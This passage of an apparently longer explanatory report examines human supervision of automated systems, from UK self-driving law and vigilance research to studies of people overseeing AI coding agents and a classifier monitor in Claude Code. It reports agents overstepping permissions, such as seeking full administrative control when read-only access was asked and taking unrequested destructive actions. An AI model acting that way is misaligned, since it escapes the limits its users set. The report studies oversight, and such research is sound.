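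The Commissions held that a feature that is safe only if somebody watches should count as mere assistance, however good it is. Most respondents to their consultation agreed, and pointed to the confusion that results when companies describe such features as self-driving, which leads drivers to rely on them too much. The report quotes the engineers Koopman and Osyk, who identified the worst case as a system that fails often enough to be dangerous but too seldom to keep its supervisor alert. The Commissions also reasoned that if the law gave the same status to cars that need watching and cars that don't, manufacturers would have less to gain from building the safer kind.

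The Commissions first proposed an exception for people who watch from a control room. A car that depended on a remote watcher could still have counted as self-driving, as long as the watcher did not steer or brake. A significant minority of respondents found it odd that watching from the driving seat would disqualify a car but the same watching from an office would not. Several developers added that their remote staff would not watch for hazards but would answer alerts, for instance by checking through the cameras whether a car could safely mount the pavement to let an ambulance past. The Commissions dropped the exception and applied the same test wherever the person sits.

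### What a transition demand must provide

A self-driving car may still need a person to drive for part of the journey. The Law Commissions reconciled this with their test by distinguishing monitoring from receptivity. SAE gives the example of a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings even though they have not been monitoring it. Similarly, a person in the driving seat can read her email and still respond when the car requests that she take control by the end of a set period. The report and the Act call this request a transition demand.

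The Commissions set three criteria. The signal must be clear and reach more than one sense, including touch, because about one person in six has some hearing loss and the user may not be looking at the dashboard. It must give her enough time to work out what is happening on the road. And the car must reduce the danger if she fails to take over, at least by coming to a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

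Section 7 of the Act requires the minister, as far as reasonably practicable, to impose these as requirements on cars that must be able to issue such demands. It adds that the car must keep driving safely and legally throughout the transition period and give another alert when the period ends.

The time allowance is the least certain of the three. A UN regulation on automated lane-keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, but a literature review for the Department for Transport found no single accepted figure. The time a person needs depends on the traffic, the light and how absorbed they are in something else. Some respondents doubted that anybody could safely take over a moving car without much more notice. The Commissions declined to fix a number, leaving each manufacturer to justify its own and the regulator to judge it. They were also cautious about what the user may do while the car drives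 itself, allowing a built-in screen that cuts out when the demand to take over begins, but not a handheld phone or sleep.

A substantial minority of respondents wanted a stricter third criterion, under which a car would qualify as self-driving only if it could leave the traffic and stop somewhere safe by itself. The Commissions replied that on motorways where every lane carries traffic, this would hold the car to a higher standard than a human driver and could delay a useful technology. But stopping in a live motorway lane is dangerous, so the risk depends heavily on how often users fail to respond. The Commissions wanted manufacturers to disclose data on how likely this is.

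### Rival views on what an inattentive person should notice

Other authorities expected more of the person in the driving seat. The Law Commissions described their rules as they stood in 2022:

- **SAE.** A level 3 user should respond to an evident failure of the vehicle even if the system has not asked. SAE's example is a burst tyre, which she would feel through the car's handling. She should switch on the hazard lights and pull over.
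- **Germany.** The driver may look away but must stay ready to perceive, and must take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. Members of the upper house suggested important road signs and bad weather as examples.
- **France.** The user must be able to take over immediately to obey a traffic officer or let an emergency vehicle pass.

Australia's National Transport Commission had recommended something similar to the French rule, but allowed the user to act without "undue" delay.

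The Law Commissions had "grave reservations" about all of these. A person who is reading may not see a road sign, let alone notice that the car has ignored it. A siren is easier to notice, but someone who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear it. They also suspected that such lists might be based on what the system cannot do, with too little regard for what an inattentive person can do. A manufacturer could then blame the user for the limitations of its own product.

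Their case is weaker for the burst tyre, which almost anybody would notice. They argued that even attentive drivers often panic and brake hard, and cited 612 deaths in US incidents involving blowouts in 2019. That figure does not show how many drivers coped, or whether software would have done better. Still, a person who looks up from email to find the car swerving is unlikely to do better than one who was already driving.

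The Commissions concluded that a self-driving feature must be safe enough even if the user responds only to a proper transition demand. If the system cannot handle floods or fire engines, it must detect this and issue a transition demand. The Commissions made an exception for events too unlikely to plan for, such as a plane landing on the motorway. They also accepted that a user should deal with a small fire inside the car, since putting out a fire is not part of driving.

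### Safe when nobody is watching

This design removes the benefit of adding a person for show. A qualified recruiter can take a hiring tool outside California's privacy rules, but a carmaker gains nothing comparable by hiring people to watch its cars. A car fails the test if it needs someone to watch it, so adding a watcher doesn't change the result. Nobody has to establish how closely a particular person was paying attention at a given time.

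A company that wants to dispense with supervision must also satisfy the minister that the vehicle meets the standard before the feature goes into use. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer, must then keep the vehicle up to that standard. The minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction or no longer meets the standard.

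A carmaker can still avoid all this by stating that the driver must watch the road. But it then gives up the main selling point, because the driver is not allowed to read her email and remains responsible for the driving.

Under the Act, the safety principles must aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The UK government's consultation on the draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes judging vehicles mainly by their behaviour, such as whether they anticipate hazards and obey traffic laws. The government rejected a numerical target, partly because collision statistics arrive too late to inform a decision made before deployment. It treats the ability to drive without human monitoring as implicit in the principles, and leaves the safety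 of handovers to other rules.

The government cites research by the American operator Waymo as evidence that unmonitored cars can meet a high standard. Over 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that results from American cities would hold on London's complex roads. The draft principles partly address this concern by requiring comparisons with human drivers to come from similar places and circumstances.

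### How much of this works for AI agents?

The main question carries over easily to the shop's refund agent. It would be whether the agent settles requests to an acceptable standard when nobody checks them. The answer would not depend on the employee who approved every proposal in three seconds. A regulator could also judge one feature at a time, under stated conditions, as section 1 does. The agent might pass for refunds of up to $50 on domestic orders and fail for anything larger.

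The Act's term "individual" would help with agents reviewed by a second AI model, as in Claude Code's auto mode. The second model is not an individual, so by analogy it would be part of the equipment. A deployer could count it towards the safety of the whole system but could not present it as human supervision.

The distinction between monitoring and receptivity also applies to AI agents. An agent could run unwatched and call a person when a case falls outside its limits. The Commissions' criteria would then require a signal she will notice, time to understand the case, and a safe outcome if she never replies. The shop's approval box gives the employee too little time for a proper check. The shop also could not rely on her to notice odd refunds scrolling past in a feed, because that would repeat the German mistake of expecting an inattentive person to spot "obvious circumstances".

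AI agents are usually easier to pause safely than cars. A car at 70 miles an hour has to keep driving while it waits for a person to respond, whereas a refund agent can usually hold the payment. Pausing can still do harm, for example if an agent cancels a customer's replacement kettle and then stalls on the refund, but a deployer can often arrange the steps so that a pause does little damage.

Speed is a bigger obstacle, because a refund would go through before a ten-second handover ended. The agent would have to ask before acting, which is approval rather than a handover in the road-law sense. Asking also works only for problems that the agent detects. A car can be built to recognise snow or the end of a motorway, but an agent that misreads the returns policy and settles on $180 has detected no problem, so it doesn't ask.

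Driving is also one task, with a licence test, a Highway Code and a known list of offences, which go some way to defining "careful and competent" and "legally". A regulator could perhaps write similar rules for an agent that handles refunds, but it is much harder to see what the rules would be for an agent with a browser, a company email account and an instruction to increase sales. Such an agent has no obvious operating conditions either, unless the deployer creates them by restricting its tools, the sums it can spend and the people it can contact.

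A regulator of AI agents would also have to decide what exactly to authorise. The minister may authorise a type of vehicle only if the assessment applies equally to every vehicle of that type. But two shops that buy the same agent may give it different instructions and access, and either may change them the next day. No public body tests an ordinary business agent before it runs unsupervised, and no company has the standing duties for it that an authorised self-driving entity has for a vehicle.

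If a regulator borrowed the test, many AI agents would probably fail it at first, and each of those would then need a supervisor who actually watches it. British road law has the same difficulty with driver assistance. It holds the driver responsible for watching a feature that seldom goes wrong, even though the Commissions drew their line at monitoring because people are bad at this kind of watching.

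## How well can people keep watching a system that rarely fails?

A person supervising an AI agent that rarely fails spends most of the time watching it work correctly. Psychologists have studied such monitoring since the Second World War, using radar displays, X-ray images and simulated cockpits. They have found that people tend to detect fewer signals the longer they watch, and miss more when signals are rare or when a machine has proved reliable. The size of these effects depends on the task, and some trained professionals do much better than the laboratory results suggest.

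### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his laboratory version of the job, a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like a clock hand, one equal step each second, and the observer had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 jumps in 20 minutes, so the observer had to report about one movement in a hundred.

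Some observers watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection of rare signals fell sharply after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of the session, but observers who took the break recovered fully. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth also looked for remedies. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that an interruption or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Shalev reports mixed results for urging. Some observers received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Others learned that an aircraft on a second display would enter a "danger zone", where they should be on high alert, and this made no difference. Because the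 call both interrupted and encouraged the observers, it is unclear which of the two helped.

An employer therefore has better evidence for giving breaks and feedback than for telling staff to concentrate. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies in which people who were told their results during training still performed better after the feedback stopped. But feedback requires someone who knows the right answers, so the shop could tell its employee which wrong refunds she had missed only if another person had gone back and found them.

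### Telling good from bad, and being willing to say so

When a supervisor starts catching a smaller share of errors, she may have become worse at recognising them, or she may still recognise them but have become more reluctant to act. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between these two explanations.

Suppose the employee is monitoring the refund agent's feed and judging how suspicious each payment looks. Wrong refunds usually look more suspicious than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, because a sound refund may be surprisingly large and a wrong one may look ordinary. She therefore needs a threshold of suspicion above which she stops a payment. The hit rate H (her catch rate) is the share of wrong refunds she stops, and the false alarm rate F is the share of sound refunds she stops.

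Two quantities describe her performance, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average suspiciousness of wrong refunds and that of sound ones. The criterion, written c, is the position of her threshold. If suspiciousness follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

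Here z converts a proportion into a standard normal score, the point, in standard deviations from the average, below which that proportion of the distribution falls. A proportion of 0.50 gives a score of 0, 0.80 gives 0.84, and 0.05 gives −1.64. A higher c means she wants more evidence before she steps in.

Suppose she stops 80% of the wrong refunds and 5% of the sound ones in her first half hour. Her d' is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. Later her hit rate falls to 67%. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

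| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half hour | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 0.67 | 0.02 | 2.49 | 0.81 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 0.67 | 0.05 | 2.08 | 0.60 |
| Later, not attending one-sixth of the time | 0.67 | 0.04 | 2.16 | 0.65 |

If her false alarms fall to 2%, she can tell good refunds from bad as well as before and has only become more reluctant to stop them. If they stay at 5%, her sensitivity has dropped. Then c also rises, but only because the formula measures her threshold from the midpoint between the two groups, which have moved closer together. If she daydreams for one-sixth of the time, her hits and false alarms both fall by a sixth, and the formulas wrongly show this as some lost sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

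Each case needs a different remedy. When the criterion has become stricter, a manager can make her more willing to step in, for instance by not blaming her for needless pauses. When sensitivity has dropped, the same encouragement could get her back to catching 80% of wrong refunds only if she also stopped about 11% of the sound ones. On a day of 600 mostly sound requests, that would hold up about 64 customers instead of 30. A slower feed would work better, as would showing the item's price next to the refund. When she is thinking about something else, neither remedy helps, but a break or an alarm might.

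### What changes during a long watch?

Researchers have argued over these explanations since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers adopt a stricter criterion over time, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they lose sensitivity. In their history of the field, which covers both studies, Klein and Feltmate point out that detections did not fall in Broadbent and Gregory's experiment, so it had no real decrement to explain. Mackworth and Taylor had observers watch a continuously moving clock hand for brief pauses. They found that sensitivity fell even when observers had to choose between alternatives, a procedure in which the criterion is irrelevant.

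To reconcile such results, Parasuraman proposed in the late 1970s that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments, people listened for 45 minutes to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and others for a repeated tone that was slightly louder than usual. Everyone's criterion became stricter, but sensitivity fell only among those judging loudness at the faster rate. By analogy, an employee who checks a fast feed of refunds against a returns policy she has memorised is at risk of losing sensitivity.

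A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found the loss in many tasks outside Parasuraman's category as well. Across 138 experimental conditions, sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 on a standardised scale.

Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this apparent loss comes from how researchers measure it. Most watchers in these experiments raise almost no false alarms. Suppose a watcher's false alarm rate is one in a thousand and her criterion then becomes stricter. Her hits will fall visibly, but with 500 harmless events in each half of the session, she may well record no false alarms in either half. A researcher who sees fewer hits and no change in false alarms will then calculate a loss of sensitivity, even though only the watcher's criterion changed.

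Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. One group also occasionally saw words for other animals, which were close enough to the targets to cause false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to only these two kinds of words, people's criterion for responding had become stricter, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, had not changed. Fraulini and colleagues objected to both the method and the argument, and Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature.

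More recent work has revived Jerison and Pickett's 1963 suggestion that people stop paying attention for a while. Researchers can test for these lapses by varying the strength of the signal. A person who is looking should hardly ever miss a very strong signal, so such misses suggest lapses. One such study found that sensitivity fell, the criterion became stricter and lapses increased. When others applied the method to a larger data set, lapses accounted for what had looked like lost sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues report that, in later studies using this method, only the criterion and lapses have been robust predictors of the decrement.

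A stricter criterion is therefore the best-supported part of the explanation. Klein and Feltmate still think it unwarranted to dismiss lost sensitivity in every situation, and Mackworth and Taylor's forced-choice result is a good reason to agree, although lapses could have contributed to it. An auditor therefore can't identify the cause of a fall in a supervisor's catch rate from that rate alone, and if the supervisor never stops a sound refund, there are no false alarms to help.

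Psychologists disagree about why attention fails. Overload theories hold that constantly making difficult distinctions drains a limited mental resource, while underload theories hold that monotony leads people to perform the task mindlessly or let their minds wander. Hemmerich and colleagues describe evidence for both, including a study in which performance declined under low and high mental load but not under moderate load. Other experiments have not always reproduced that result, so it is too early to base a supervisor's workload on it.

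### When errors are rare

A watcher's criterion for reporting a signal may become stricter partly because their expectations change. People tend to overestimate how often signals will appear, and they report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supported this account.

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

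*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people's criterion much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be too high, but nearly every experiment found a shift in the same direction.

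In the same meta-analysis, telling searchers after every image whether they had been right made the shift larger, which complicates the advice to give people feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches people to expect nothing. In a mammography experiment, feedback that exaggerated people's misses had the opposite effect and made them too ready to report a cancer. If a shop tells its employee every day that 99% of her approvals were correct, she might become less likely to catch the next error. Showing her a list of the wrong refunds she approved might help her catch it.

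Detection gets worse still for extremely rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A game has trivial stakes, and the players were not security staff, but many business agents would have to make errors about this rarely to be worth deploying. If the refund agent gets one request in a thousand wrong, an employee who sees 600 a day will meet a wrong refund roughly every other day. Most of the laboratory studies that Caruso and colleagues combined had targets at least twenty times as often, in 2% to 5% of images.

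Researchers have found it hard to reduce misses of rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven improved detection of rare targets. It gave people short bursts of searching with common targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Airports already mix simulated threats into real X-ray images. The failure of paired searching is a reason for caution about two-person reviews like Uber's, because two people who expect to find nothing may both require strong evidence before reporting a problem.

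### When the machine is usually right

People in the search experiments did the whole job themselves. A supervisor instead checks work that a machine has already done, and her experience with the machine affects how closely she looks.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993 with a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch any faults the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for one group and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for another. People caught about 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied but only about 33% when it was constant, which the experimenters called complacency.

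Participants caught nearly all the failures when watching the gauges was their only task. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other work to do, and most people in an office have some. A supervisor who answers customers' emails while an agent runs is more like the participants who were also flying. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found the same pattern in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

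The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency" because it sounds like a reproach. Someone with several jobs is right to look less often at a machine that seldom fails, and even if she divides her time as well as possible, she will miss some failures while looking elsewhere. On this view, she is complacent only if she looks less often than she should. That standard judges her fairly, but it doesn't make the arrangement any safer. If the best use of her time still lets most failures through, the deployer has given her a job that she can't do well enough.

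### Ironies of automation

A supervisor who notices a failure must then work out what happened and take over. Engineers call it the "out-of-the-loop" problem when automation has left a person poorly prepared to do this. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes failing to detect the problem from failing to understand it, either of which delays a solution.

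In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, from none to full automation, and then the system failed. Those who had used full automation took longer to make decisions and understood the situation less well than those who had been working manually. The loss of understanding was smaller when people had stayed involved in the decisions. People could still see the relevant information, so Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working through a problem to passively receiving the answer.

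In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, explained why such problems are built into automation. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. People often have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for much more than half an hour when very little happens. An alarm could detect failures instead, but somebody would still have to notice if the alarm stopped working.

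Bainbridge argued that operators lose the skills they need to take over if they don't use them. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. The machine hands over when something unusual has happened, so operators need more skill than normal when they have had the least practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. One of her suggestions was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift.

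She also argued that if a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than its staff can, the staff cannot check each decision in real time by working it out again. They can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. This matters less for a refund, which an employee can recalculate in a few minutes, than for a large program an agent has written or a fraud investigation it has assembled from hundreds of records.

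When an agent can pause safely, its supervisor has more time than the operators Bainbridge described. But the extra time does not restore the skill of an employee who hasn't settled a refund claim herself for a year.

### Professionals at work

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters impose dull tasks with no consequences. Field evidence gives him some support. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) counted 608 studies of the decrement in a medical database, but only four had looked for it in real work. An early study of radar operators found it after 30 to 45 minutes. A later study of 16 operators did not, nor did one that compared baggage screeners who worked for 20 minutes with others who could work for up to an hour. In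 Norwegian breast screening, the number of cancers found fell by about 5% over the first hundred cases, while false alarms fell by 19%.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed the work of 360 experts in England who had examined the mammograms of more than a million women. The share of cancers they detected did not change over as many as 200 cases without a break, which took most of them more than two hours. Over the same stretch, their time per case fell from about 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, nearly all of it because they raised fewer false alarms.

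These experts may still have been adopting a stricter criterion, as laboratory watchers do. The researchers suggest that the experts started out so cautious that becoming stricter mainly excluded women with minimal signs of cancer. Unlike a refund employee with a daily quota, the experts also chose when to take breaks, worked at their own pace and knew that a miss could be fatal.

People who perform steadily can still miss cases. Screening found cancer in 8,761 women in the study, but another 2,046 were diagnosed within three years because of symptoms. Some of those cancers may not have been visible on the original images. Expertise seems to do little to reduce the effects of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and American airport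 screeners missed more targets when targets were rare.

Research on automated driving gives Hancock's critics some support. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which drivers became worse over time at detecting critical events, even under realistic conditions. Drivers who supervise automation have to catch brief events at a pace they don't control, which makes their task more like watching Mackworth's clock than reading medical scans.

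### Watching a feed and answering prompts

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that quickly disappear, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals last. Monitoring an agent differs from approving its actions in the same way. A payment in a scrolling feed is a brief signal, so Mackworth's results probably apply to it fairly well. An approval box stays open until the employee answers, so they can't miss it by looking away for a second.

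The research on rare targets and reliable automation fits approval better. Each prompt demands a decision, almost every correct answer is yes, and the agent has already recommended an answer. Habit may matter as well. Caruso and colleagues list ingrained motor responses among the influences on rare-target misses, and clicking yes four hundred times could ingrain that response in an employee. But this is still an inference from studies of X-ray images and engine gauges, and researchers have only recently begun to test it on people supervising AI agents.

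Most of these experiments also used errors that people could see. If an approval box shows only the amount of a refund, and wrong refunds are no larger on average than sound ones, the employee can't tell which are wrong. However strict or lenient she is, she will stop the same share of both, so H equals F and d' is zero throughout her shift.

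## How well do people supervise AI agents?

Researchers have begun to measure how many of an AI agent's errors people catch, mostly by studying people who use agents to write software. Their results vary widely. Supervisors stopped 14% of dangerous commands in one experiment and 60% of unrequested actions in another. The experiments differed in what the supervisors saw, how often the agent asked and how common the errors were.

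### One dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic began to make auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each action, the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence behind the change. Its main experiment involved 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the purpose and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ever ran.)

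The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). The classifier, the model that checks commands in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, the figure was about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This resembles the vigilance decrement that Mackworth found with his clock. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster to click through them from the start. Without the testers' false alarm rate, we also can't tell whether the late group was worse at recognising danger or only more reluctant to refuse. Their refusal rate for dangerous commands was only slightly higher than the roughly 3% at which people refuse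 all of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use.

### What the person added to the classifier

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused 6 commands that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
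| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the classifier to approve each command would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stops 89.0%, so the person adds about half a percentage point.

People tended to miss the same dangerous commands as the classifier. They refused 14.6% of the commands that it blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those that it wrongly allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognize as dangerous. The estimate is rough and six is a small number, but the overlap matters because a second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first.

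The combined figure also depends on who makes the final decision. If the classifier only flags commands and the person decides, a dangerous command is stopped only when both object to it, which happened 137 times, or 13%. The true figure should be higher, because a flag would probably make people more careful than these testers were. If the person instead reviews only the commands that the classifier has passed, she may look less closely because she knows a machine has checked them, and could add even fewer than 6 catches.

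These results may not hold for other kinds of error. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and the experiment tested it on plainly dangerous commands. Many of an agent's mistakes look harmless when each action is checked on its own. When the refund agent pays $180 for a $40 kettle, it uses a permitted tool to pay an amount the shop pays out every day. A classifier given only the payment can't detect the mistake, though an employee who opens the order can.

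The classifier compares actions with what the user asked for. In one incident at Anthropic, someone wanted read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier caught the mismatch. It might also catch some wrong refunds if the shop let it read the order. But the experiment did not measure how often the classifier and the person catch the same errors of judgement. The person might catch many that the classifier misses, or none if the approval box shows her only the amount.

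### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and an agent that interrupts less is easier to sell, so the company had an interest in a low score for human review. It reports that users on its business plans who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode works better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let 11% of the commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

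The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own code. Someone who approved a destructive command in a disposable environment may have correctly judged that it could do no harm there. Developers with a real project at risk might refuse more often. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Nobody knows how large either effect was. They are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%, but the 14% may not apply to a bank or a hospital.

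Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. This advice can be consistent with the experiment, because an engineer checking one change she knows is important is in a different position from a tester who has just clicked through 50 routine prompts. But the experiment covered only the tester's situation, so it doesn't show how often an engineer like her would catch a problem.

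### What an approval rate can prove

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a figure of 93% and attributed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, to frequent prompts. Fatigue would produce a high approval rate, but so would careful supervision of an agent that rarely proposes bad actions. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

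Let p be the share of an agent's proposals that are harmful, H the supervisor's catch rate and F the share of sound proposals that she refuses. Her approval rate A is then:

A = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)

Suppose one in a thousand of an agent's proposals is harmful, and its supervisor rejects 3% of the sound ones, perhaps because she has changed her mind about what she wants. She approves 96.9% of all proposals if she catches every harmful one and 97.0% if she catches none. An auditor who saw only her approval rate could not tell which of these was happening.

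A supervisor's refusal rate is more informative when the agent often makes errors. If one proposal in ten is harmful, a supervisor who refuses 3% of proposals must have approved at least 70% of the harmful ones. A long record also helps. The employee who approved every refund proposal for six months would have seen about 75,000 of them at 600 a day. If the agent gets one in a thousand wrong, she approved about 75 wrong refunds. But that conclusion requires an estimate of the agent's error rate that doesn't depend on her approvals.

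Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval before it starts work. In an April article on trustworthy agents, Anthropic wrote that users tend to most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. The rejection rate makes it hard to argue that these users are just reluctant to say no. But it doesn't measure how well they catch bad plans, because a user may also reject a good plan that isn't the one she had in mind.

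### Sessions without prompts

The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. About 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. By Anthropic's count, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules with much the same effect, such as permission to run any Python program. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

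Some of these people were probably working on isolated machines, where approval prompts add very little protection. But even if a company requires its developers to use manual mode, the developers' own rules could approve nearly everything automatically.

Anthropic also compared outcomes in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained unrequested harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other level of severity Anthropic tested.

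This evidence comes from real work, unlike the experiment's, but flagged sessions are not a random sample. If each mode produced 24 seriously harmful sessions, and the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the harm was equal. Something like this could happen if the classifier's blocks tended to trigger flags. Users also choose their mode, and those with the most delicate work may prefer to approve each step. The result is consistent with the experiment but too weak to confirm it.

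### Code that looked fine

The testers could have recognised the dangerous command by reading the prompt. Supervisors often have a harder task, which is to find a mistake in the agent's finished work that nobody has pointed out. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it had a visible failure: it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

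Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 usable tasks (39%). They handed in faulty code in the other 43, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond what the experiment required, but much of it could not have found the problem. In one task, the agent's function for totaling a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this error. A participant had to think of testing a charge together with an equal refund, and notice that the balance should have been zero.

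Dissanayake and colleagues traced where people fell short. In 40 tasks, participants examined a risk that the requirements raised, and in 35 they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of those 35, they looked at the evidence but didn't see what it meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They repaired the defect correctly in the remaining 26, and fixed two more defects by other routes.

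Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They were about equally confident in both cases, so a deployer will learn little by asking its supervisors whether they checked properly.

People seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is at most suggestive.

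The tasks were short and artificial, and several participants said that little was at stake. Some defects were also much harder than others. Participants fixed 75% of them in the billing task and 8% in another, so a different choice of tasks would have produced a different average. The agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the same participants would probably catch fewer of the silent defects, proportionally, from an agent that was almost always right.

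### Changing when the agent asks

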